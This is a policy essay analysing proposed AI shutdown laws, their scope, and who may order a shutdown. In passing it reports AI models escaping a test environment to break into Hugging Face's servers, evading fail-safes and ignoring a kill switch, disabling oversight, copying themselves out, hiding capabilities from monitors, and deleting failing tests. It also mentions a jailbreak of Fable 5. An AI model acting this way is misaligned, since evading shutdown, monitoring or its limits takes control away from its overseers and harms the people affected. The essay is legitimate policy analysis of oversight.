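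The Act mostly leaves out the case that prompted it, an unreleased model in a structured test. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). OpenAI described the break-in as part of an internal evaluation, so it would probably have had no duty to report it, and the Secretary could not have issued an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether the Act would cover such an incident, and the German broadcaster DW reported that the switch would not stop a product in testing.

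The Act might still have some effect on an unreleased model. A company that already qualifies through an older model must be able to shut down its own "covered technology", which is defined only by training cost. On this reading, OpenAI would have needed a way to shut down the unreleased model too. A government lawyer could also argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. A company's lawyer would answer that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the Act doesn't define.

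| Case | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act, duty to keep a switch | AI Kill Switch Act, incident report and emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Downloadable weights, no hosted revenue | Covered, but only for copies the developer controls | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
| Unreleased model in a structured test | Covered from before training begins | Arguable, if the company qualifies through another model | Probably not covered |

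The table assumes that each model is above SB 1047's thresholds. On that assumption, the vetoed Californian bill would have dealt with the Hugging Face case better than the federal bill the case inspired, because it required a shutdown switch before training started. Even so, complying with SB 1047 wouldn't have alerted OpenAI that its agents were loose.

In the yearly revision, the Secretary can change only the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology", though Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which incidents count. The size tests can therefore change every year, but the exemption for testing stays until Congress amends the Act.

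The Secretary could also try to apply the duty to downloadable models, since the factors to consider include how a company makes its weights available. But a company that publishes weights can't stop other people from running the model on their own computers. Applying the duty to such companies would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of large models. If Congress wants that ban, it should probably debate it openly.

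### What counts as losing control

The Act lists four kinds of covered incident, which a company must report within 15 days of learning of them:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
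- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The examples in the last definition include a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and obtaining its own weights.

Only the second kind has a minimum level of harm. On a literal reading, a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make the program pass has pursued an unintended goal, and the company must tell the Department of Homeland Security. A company that handles 5 million requests a day, with one such incident per million, would have to file 1,825 reports a year. The staff reading them would soon struggle to find the one that mattered. A harm threshold would solve the volume problem but exclude early warnings, such as a model that hides what it can do and hasn't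 yet hurt anyone. It might be better to require immediate reports of interference with a shutdown and a quarterly count of minor incidents.

The words "developer or operator" are also unclear, because they could mean either party or both. Suppose a customer runs the model as part of its own service and deliberately uses it to do $200 million of damage, which the developer didn't intend. If conduct is unintended whenever either of them didn't intend it, the Act covers deliberate misuse as well as models that go wrong by themselves. If neither can have intended it, the Act covers only models that go wrong by themselves.

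There is a good reason to exempt testing: testers try to provoke models into sabotage and concealment, and a company that had to report each success would be inclined to test less. But the exemption could be limited to conduct that stays inside the test environment. Companies would keep their reason to test, but they would have to report an attack on another company's servers.

### Kennedy's emergency button

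Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked, is simpler. By Kennedy's account, reported by Anews, it applies to advanced models sold in the United States and lets the company decide when to use the switch, with no role for the federal government. His worst case is a model that keeps improving itself until people can no longer control it. As he describes it, the bill has the same gap as Lieu's: it wouldn't cover models that aren't being sold, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that helped to break into Hugging Face.

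Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Paul worried that the mandate could reach search engines as well as medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy refused because it would cause more delay. Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

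Paul's objection about scope is much weaker against Lieu's bill. A firm that earns $20 million a year from prescription software built on someone else's model is far below the revenue threshold, and the doctors who use the software aren't offering a model to anyone. His objection is stronger for search engines. A search company that answers queries with its own frontier model and earns over $500 million from it would need a switch, though only for the model, not for ordinary search results. He could also point out that the Secretary may widen the definitions every year.

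His procedural point is fair, since a bill that affects a whole industry deserves hearings. But Congress has already spent years studying AI. Fox News notes that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to sketch a roadmap, and Congress has not put guardrails on AI development since. Kennedy would not have much reason to accept another committee unless it had a deadline and, preferably, a draft bill to report on.

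Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then lapses.

### Standards for finding agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, focuses on the organisations whose networks AI agents run on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access at any moment (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents, while other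 organisations would get guidance.

This bill addresses slow detection, the main delay in the Hugging Face case. It also lets people other than the developer stop an agent. A bank that sees an agent copying customer records can revoke the agent's access without waiting for the model company or the government. Many organisations apparently can't do this today. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, had forecast 60%.

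The bill has two weaknesses. Outside government, a standard works only if people adopt it, and the companies that most need an inventory of their agents are probably the least likely to keep one. An intruder's agent also won't register itself, so monitoring has to catch it by its behaviour. Some of the bill's supporters would gain from it. Infoblox, which sells software for managing the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for favouring standards that build on that system.

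Lieu's and Gottheimer's bills complement each other more than they compete. A bank can remove an agent from its own network but can't stop the same model from attacking another bank. The model company can stop the model everywhere but may not see what it is doing inside a bank.

### Copies that the developer can't reach

The most obvious technical objection is that software is easy to copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones and laptops and across networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that clever models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports Lieu's bill, says that in controlled testing,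 models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

Wilson's objection is strong for small models but much weaker for the ones the Act covers. A frontier model generally needs a server full of expensive chips, so the AI on a phone is usually either a smaller model or a link to one that the developer hosts and can stop. An escaped copy would have to find such a server and keep using it without the owner noticing, which is harder than copying a file, though a model that can break into companies might manage it. The Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, which would at least require a report at the step before an escape. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters went further, because it would have given somebody a way to shut down an escaped copy.

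The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. A switch that runs on the same computers as the model would be useless in that case. Engineers can put the switch where the model has no access, such as in the power supply or in network equipment with separate passwords. Lieu's bill requires a "technical capability" but doesn't require it to be independent of the model, so this essential point would depend on CISA's rules.

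These limits affect r, the share of risk removed, in the earlier break-even calculation, where a mandate is worth its cost if p × L × r is greater than C. To estimate r, multiply the share of risk from copies the company controls by the chance that someone notices in time and the chance that the switch works. If these are 60%, 50% and 90%, r is 0.27. If the duty costs the covered companies $100 million a year and the disaster would cost $100 billion, the mandate is worth its cost when the yearly chance of disaster is above about 0.37%. The possibility of an unstoppable escaped copy lowers r, but it doesn't make the switch pointless unless nearly all of the risk comes from such copies.

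### Services that stop with the model

The cost C must also include unnecessary shutdowns. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that businesses have built models into their workflows, which a sudden shutdown could disrupt. If there were a 5% chance each year of a mistaken shutdown that cost customers $2 billion, C would double to $200 million and the break-even probability would double to 0.74%.

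The harm from a shutdown depends mostly on whether the work can wait. If the lender's scoring software runs on the hosted model, a shutdown adds 285 files a day to its queue, the same as if the lender stopped the software itself. A three-day shutdown leaves 855 files, which take about 143 hours to clear and cost $7,000. A month-long shutdown leaves about 6,000 files, and applicants wait weeks for an answer. A hospital that uses the model to monitor patients overnight can't postpone that work.

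The usual reply is to have a fallback. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security firm, advises companies to list the models they depend on and prepare for losing them. He expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they probably depend on the same few frontier models and have less money to pay for several. The backup measure in Lieu's bill would help those companies if the model company had to provide the backup. But if the backup is an earlier version of the model, it may share the fault that caused the shutdown. A different model would also change a scoring product's scores, so the lender would need to have tested it in advance.

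Services can also be interrupted without a shutdown law. In June, Anthropic suspended two models for all users under an export rule unrelated to kill switches. Lieu's supporters can fairly answer that a graduated framework would make such stops smaller and easier to plan for, provided that officials use its less severe measures.

### A new point of attack

Opponents with a background in security worry that attackers could use a mandatory shutdown switch. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data while guaranteeing the government access, and in 1994 researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The piece argues that the bill would likewise build a point of failure into banks, power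 grids and water systems.

The piece concedes that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of people's messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The two also differ in where the weakness is located, which seems to me more important.

The Clipper Chip created a backdoor where none had existed. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, as can an attacker who takes over the company's administrative systems. For hosted models, the Act mainly requires companies to keep and organise a power they have. It adds some risk, because a switch that staff can use quickly is also quick for an attacker to use, and someone might forge an order from the department.

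Good design can reduce that risk without making the switch slower. If one employee holds the switch, there might be a 1% chance each year that a thief gets her credentials, and a 5% chance that nobody can reach her in an emergency. If any two of five employees can trigger it together, the chance that a thief gets two sets of credentials falls to about 0.1%, and the chance that fewer than two employees are reachable falls to about 0.003%. These figures assume that the five fail independently, so one successful scam aimed at the whole team would invalidate them.

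CyberScoop's piece also asks which foreign government would want American AI agents that American companies must be able to switch off. The worry is reasonable, but the June export controls had already given foreign customers reason for it, and it applies to any hosted American model. The bill could make it worse mainly by adding a new official who can order a stop.

### False confidence

Critics still raise the objection Newsom made with his 2024 veto. CyberScoop's piece calls revenue and computing power poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue agent is, and DW notes that even a mandatory switch depends on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Guccione accepts that a switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself, but thinks it would set a baseline for emergencies and give customers something to check besides a vendor's promises.

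Some of the bill's supporters expect it to speed AI up. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can shut down their agents will put them into higher-stakes markets. If he is right, the extra uses would offset some of the safety gain. A switch that removes 27% of the risk from each use leaves 73%, so total risk would rise if companies increased risky uses by more than 37%. Nobody has measured how companies would respond. The extra uses would bring benefits too, but that makes the case for the switch partly economic, and its supporters should defend it on that basis.

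Practising a shutdown can show a company whether its confidence is justified. If the model company switched its model off for ten minutes every quarter, it would lose about $150,000 of its $2 billion in yearly revenue. Doing this while the lender's officers are at their desks would show the company's engineers whether the switch works and its customers whether their fallbacks work. The Act's text doesn't require such a drill, but CISA could require one in its rules.

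## Deciding who may order a shutdown

The U.S. government has already taken a frontier model offline without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic under export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from rival states. In response, the company suspended two models for all users. The dispute that followed raised most of the issues a shutdown law has to settle, including who decides, what evidence they need and how a company gets a mistake corrected.

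### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to the public only days earlier. It was a version of the company's powerful Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which cites Axios.

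The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

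The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. An outside laboratory could probably have settled much of this within days by giving several models the same code and comparing what they found. But the law didn't assign anyone to run such a test, and the order didn't depend on the result.

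In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

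The order therefore ended in a deal that the company was in a weak position to refuse. The model company in the running example earns $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown would cost it about $99 million. Officials who can keep a model offline indefinitely can ask for almost anything in return for restoring it, including duties Congress never enacted.

### Whether export law allowed it

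Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal basis plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The main legal uncertainty is whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving someone a model's weights would fit this description. But users of a hosted model never see the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.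 In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best reply is that someone can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of release, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work out the program's source code. The essay also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals.

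Rozenshtein's deeper criticism is of the process, which he describes as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He wants Congress to write meaningful standards and define a procedure. The letter's secrecy made the problem worse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Another developer whose model had a similar flaw couldn't tell whether that model would be next.

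Supporters of light regulation object to the power itself. R Street, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every vulnerability, since all software has flaws that need fixing. Anthropic similarly said that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The objection is strong against an order based on a narrow jailbreak but much weaker against a law that requires evidence of a likely catastrophe.

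### Competing designs

The proposals now before legislators differ on who may order a shutdown, what that person must show, whether a court must review the order first, how long it lasts and what happens to a company that ignores it.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred and may then require any action proportionate to its nature and immediacy. The House text sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons, but the Secretary must report the determination to Congress.

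The Secretary's power is too narrow because it applies only after an incident has happened, so the Secretary can't use it to prevent a disaster that officials expect. It is also too broad, because some covered incidents involve no harm and an official who wanted a pretext for an order could probably find one. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The Act is clear about who decides but much less clear about when an order is justified.

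The FRONTIER Act gives a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, two departments could give the same company different orders about the same model.

California's proposal comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that a state agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency, a shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passes. The state's emergency services office would then investigate the incident.

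The developer would still have the first chance to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases where the company is unable to do so. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on shutdown authority.

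Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, a judge would decide whether to order a shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, drawing on Politico, reports that an independent evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the disasters the bill covers would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to take its evidence to the judge, and no other federal body could order a halt. To prevent a repeat of June, the bill would also have to stop Commerce from bypassing the judge with another export letter.

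Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, proposes a new AI security agency. For a credible and acute threat, it could carry out a 72-hour review and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency made an independently validated written finding within 30 days. Less serious problems would call for milder remedies, so a narrow jailbreak like the one Anthropic described might require only a patch and monitoring.

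| Design | Who orders | What proof | Court first? | How long | Cost of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | None made public | No | Until the department lifts it | Fines or prison under export law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that an incident has occurred | No | No end date | Up to $20 million a day |
| California's report | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | No, but a court may suspend the order | Until the danger passes | For the legislature to set |
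| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evidence of a foreseeable, imminent disaster above the bill's threshold | Yes | For the judge to set | Contempt of court |
| Rasser's agency | A new AI security agency | A credible, acute threat, then a validated finding | No, but courts review the result | 30 days without a written finding | For Congress to set |

Each proposer gains something from its design. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the report as an answer to President Trump's failure to regulate, and many expect Gavin Newsom to run for president. His panel now recommends a shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047, which he vetoed. Anthropic lost two products to a sudden order five months before Politico reported on Anthropic's draft, and a high threshold and a judge would both protect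 the company from another such order. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act have less obvious interests, although a kill switch is popular with voters. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would be giving the power to a Republican administration that had just used a similar one controversially.

All of these designs except Rasser's would probably have blocked the June order, and Rasser's might have allowed a milder version. Amazon's researchers seem to have found the jailbreak while testing the model, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. A few known software flaws also fall far short of the disasters in Anthropic's bill or California's report. Blocking the order would have been the right result if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was correct, but if Sacks was right, it would have left a cyber weapon in public hands until someone used it.

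### Who else could give the order

A commission could also order shutdowns. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative that would create one with the power to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and to certify frontier companies every year. A commission of several members is harder for one politician to control, but it needs a rule for urgent cases, such as letting any two members issue an order that lasts until the full commission meets.

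Most of the designs direct shutdown orders to the developer, but an order could also go to whoever owns the computers. This would help if the developer refused to act or had lost control. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and didn't respond to a kill switch, so someone had to stop it manually. Al Bayan's account of the California report includes coordination between developers and cloud providers. But switching off a data centre can also stop other customers' work, so a law that allows such orders should require the owner to be able to isolate one customer's machines.

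Some critics would give the power to an independent body rather than to governments or companies. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, an executive at an online retailer, argues for an international authority with no financial interest. This would reduce the risk that one government uses the power against its opponents. But the authority could enforce its orders only through the governments that host the computers, so those governments would in effect have a veto. In the same article, Ryoji Morii, who runs a consulting firm, says that officials can abuse a shutdown power if it is too concentrated, and that nobody will use it in time if it is too widely shared.

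### Seven days under the AI Kill Switch Act

Suppose agents running on the model company's hosted model are breaking into other firms' networks and hiding this from the company's monitors, causing $1 million of damage an hour. The company thinks its model isn't responsible and refuses to act. Concealment from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident, so the Secretary can order a suspension without waiting for damage to reach any threshold.

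| Time after the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The Secretary orders the company to suspend the model. |
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the model's weights and activity logs, notifies users and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks, for example by inspecting the site. |
| Hour 48 | The company's right to petition the Secretary for reconsideration expires. A petition doesn't suspend the order. |
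| Hour 168 | If the company petitioned at hour 48 and the Secretary hasn't answered within five days, the petition has failed. |
| Day 60 | The company's right to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington expires. |

Obeying the order for the whole week would cost the company about $38 million in revenue, while defying it could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million for the week. The Secretary can impose the penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider the company's culpability and good faith, so the actual penalty might be much lower. The Act also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, which would probably cover a failure to notify a few users but not a decision to keep the model running.

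The maximum fine of $20 million a day works best against smaller companies. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model loses more than that in revenue each day it obeys a shutdown order. At $50 billion a year, the fine is only about 15% of a day's revenue. The Act partly deals with this by letting the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue for an injunction, since a company that ignored one would be in contempt of court. If Congress wants the fine itself to deter the largest companies, it could set the fine as a share of the model's daily revenue.

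If the company petitions two hours after the order instead of using all 48 hours, the Secretary's five days end at hour 122, almost two days sooner. The text also doesn't require the company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so it could file on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order. Appeals courts generally have that power, though they usually expect a company to ask the agency first.

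Counting silence as refusal gives the company an answer when the Secretary could otherwise delay indefinitely by never ruling on the petition. But it also lets the department reject a petition without anyone reading it. The company may then reach court without written reasons to dispute, and the judges will have little to review except what the department's lawyers write afterwards.

The missing end date matters more. The company might fix the fault on day three, but the Act doesn't oblige the Secretary to lift the order when the danger has passed. The Act also doesn't provide compensation if the order was a mistake. The lender, whose scoring software runs on the model, would have about 1,400 applications waiting after a week. It couldn't challenge the order under the Act, because only the company has the right to petition.

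### The same emergency with a judge first

Under Anthropic's design, the agents keep causing damage until the evaluator, the department and the judge have all acted. If the evaluator raises the alarm within two hours, the department's lawyers file ten hours later and the judge rules twelve hours after that, the order comes at hour 24, after $24 million of damage. If the evaluator takes the full 72 hours, the lawyers take a day and the judge takes two days, the order comes at hour 144, after $144 million of damage. A Secretary who needs four hours to decide would limit the damage to $4 million.

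The judge might also refuse. At $1 million an hour, the agents would take almost six weeks to reach the draft's $1 billion threshold, and the company could argue that it would fix the problem before then. The department would have to persuade the judge that the attacks were likely to spread, which would be hard on the first day. A threshold this high protects companies from orders like the one in June, but it also excludes many attacks that most people would want stopped.

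The department would depend on the evaluator for much of its evidence, and the company may pay the evaluator as long as payment doesn't affect the evaluator's independence. Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, according to CalMatters. An evaluator who wants next year's contract may take all 72 hours to make sure. The California report suggests that state officials might assign evaluators to companies, which would reduce this pressure.

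Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and these orders normally last up to 14 days. If the bill let the department request one and kept a judge on call at night and on weekends, the delay might shrink to a few hours. But the judge would have to decide a technical dispute very quickly, without having seen the evidence before. Judges in that position may tend to defer to the government when it invokes national security, which would make review faster but less valuable.

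Some plaintiffs are already going straight to court under existing law. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, asking for a freeze on frontier development. These plaintiffs don't need an official to agree there is an emergency. But to get a preliminary injunction, they generally have to show that they are likely to win under laws written for other purposes. They are also asking judges to control years of development, when a judge is much better placed to decide whether one model should stay offline for a week.

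### Weighing the two mistakes

Giving an official the first decision risks a needless shutdown, and giving it to a judge risks delay while a real disaster unfolds. Suppose a needless shutdown would do harm F before anyone reversed it, and waiting for a judge would allow extra harm D if the danger were real. If q is the chance that the danger is real, and the judge always decides correctly, it is better to order first when:

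q > F / (F + D)

Suppose many hospitals use the model to monitor patients overnight, and one more patient dies each day across all of them without it. At the usual value of $10 million per life, a needless seven-day shutdown does $70 million of harm. If the danger is real and the judge rules 20 hours later than the Secretary would, the delay does $20 million of harm. The Secretary should then act before the judge rules only if the danger is at least 78% likely to be real.

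| Situation | Harm of a needless shutdown (F) | Harm of waiting (D) | Order first if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $70 million | $20 million | 78% |
| The judge rules 140 hours later than the Secretary would | $70 million | $140 million | 33% |
| Damage of $50 million an hour | $70 million | $1 billion | 7% |
| The order mostly spares hospitals | $7 million | $20 million | 26% |
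| Reversing the mistake takes 18 days, as in June | $180 million | $20 million | 90% |

The case for letting officials order a shutdown before a judge reviews it depends more on how fast the harm happens than on how large it might become, because a judge can stop a slow disaster in time. Officials can also act on much weaker evidence if the order is limited, for example to suspending the agents while leaving the hospitals' accounts running. The least restrictive measure in California's report therefore helps the official as well as the company. The word "proportionate" in the AI Kill Switch Act should have a similar effect, but it gives a company less to rely on in court.

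The calculation understates D if the model could copy itself to independent servers while the judge was deciding. Al Bayan notes the California report's acknowledgment that models are hard to disable on such servers. Waiting 20 hours could then mean losing the only chance to stop the model. This is the best argument for letting an official act before a judge rules. It applies when there is some evidence that a model is trying to escape, so legislators could reserve the fastest procedure for those cases and send jailbreaks and misuse to a judge.

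The calculation also leaves out harm that is hard to measure. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the June order hurt the people who defend networks against cyberattacks, although its purpose was to stop attackers. The order also angered Europeans. Some European lawmakers concluded that the EU needed its own AI because Washington could cut off the AI they use. Rasser adds that unpredictable shutdowns push foreign customers towards Chinese models. If he is right, a needless shutdown keeps doing harm after the model comes back.

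Letting officials order a shutdown before a company has tried to contain a problem may also make companies less willing to report incidents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company must report covered incidents to the official who can suspend its model because of them. A company that expects a week offline has a reason to decide that a strange event doesn't count as an incident. California's design gives companies a better incentive to report, because the state would step in only if the company failed to contain the problem itself.

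### Political abuse

Some people suspected that the June export order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. According to TechRound, a federal judge found that the label was likely unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

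This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, since they may have believed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Rasser says his case for reform doesn't depend on their motive, because officials should follow a fair procedure even when their evidence is good. But lawmakers should assume that some future official will be tempted to act out of hostility, and the easiest protection is to require written reasons. An official who has to explain why one model is dangerous will find it awkward to ignore a rival model with the same flaw. The AI Kill Switch Act offers little protection of this kind. It also exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to compare how the department treats different companies.

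Requiring a court order before a shutdown protects companies better, though not completely. A hostile department could still choose which company to take to court, and an investigation alone might frighten customers and investors. Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. If only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, as in Anthropic's draft, a company with friends in the administration might avoid one. California's officials could act against such a company, but Anthropic's draft might override their power. A governor may also have political reasons for a shutdown, and a California order could take a model away from a hospital in Ohio, whose patients have no vote in California.

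Rasser's main answer is to make the agency hard for politicians and companies to influence. He suggests fixed terms for its leaders, public findings, and funding from Congress instead of the industry. The agency would also need staff who could check a claim quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal body that evaluates models, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped body would cost $84 million a year, which is less than the model company in the running example would lose in one 18-day shutdown.

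### Constitutional objections

Companies would probably challenge any shutdown power under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which normally entitles them to a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let officials halt dangerous mining before a hearing. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to respond within five days, the same period as in the AI Kill Switch Act.

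Under the mining law, a stop order expired after thirty days unless officials held a public hearing near the mine. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such safeguard. The Act would probably survive a general constitutional challenge, but a company kept offline for three months without a hearing or stated reasons would have a good argument that its own treatment was unconstitutional. California's rule that an order ends when the danger ends would help officials answer that argument, if someone outside the agency can decide when the danger has ended.

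Free speech objections are harder to assess because courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count as speech, or whose speech they would be. Users could also claim a right to receive information. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, made the related point that the emergency sanctions law, one possible basis for the order, doesn't let the government restrict "informational materials". Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A statute such as the AI Kill Switch Act would remove the major questions objection by giving that permission explicitly.

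The government would probably rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Court upheld a law that would close the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the law aimed to protect Americans' data, not to suppress speech. An order to stop a model from hacking also has a purpose unrelated to speech. But the government must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. If disabling the model's ability to run code would stop the attacks, shutting down the whole model would unnecessarily restrict the speech of students and novelists who use it for other things. An order under California's rule would be easier to defend than a full shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act, unless the Secretary had interpreted "proportionate" strictly.

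American surveillance law offers a compromise between the two procedures. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could work the same way. The Secretary would suspend the model at once, and the order would lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. In the hospital example, this would limit the harm of a needless shutdown to about $70 million and still stop a real attack after four hours.

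The compromise would also change what happens if the department does nothing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the petition fails after five days without action and the model stays off. With automatic expiry, the model would come back on. A dangerous model might then return because a government lawyer missed a deadline, so the court should be able to grant a short extension on a simple request.

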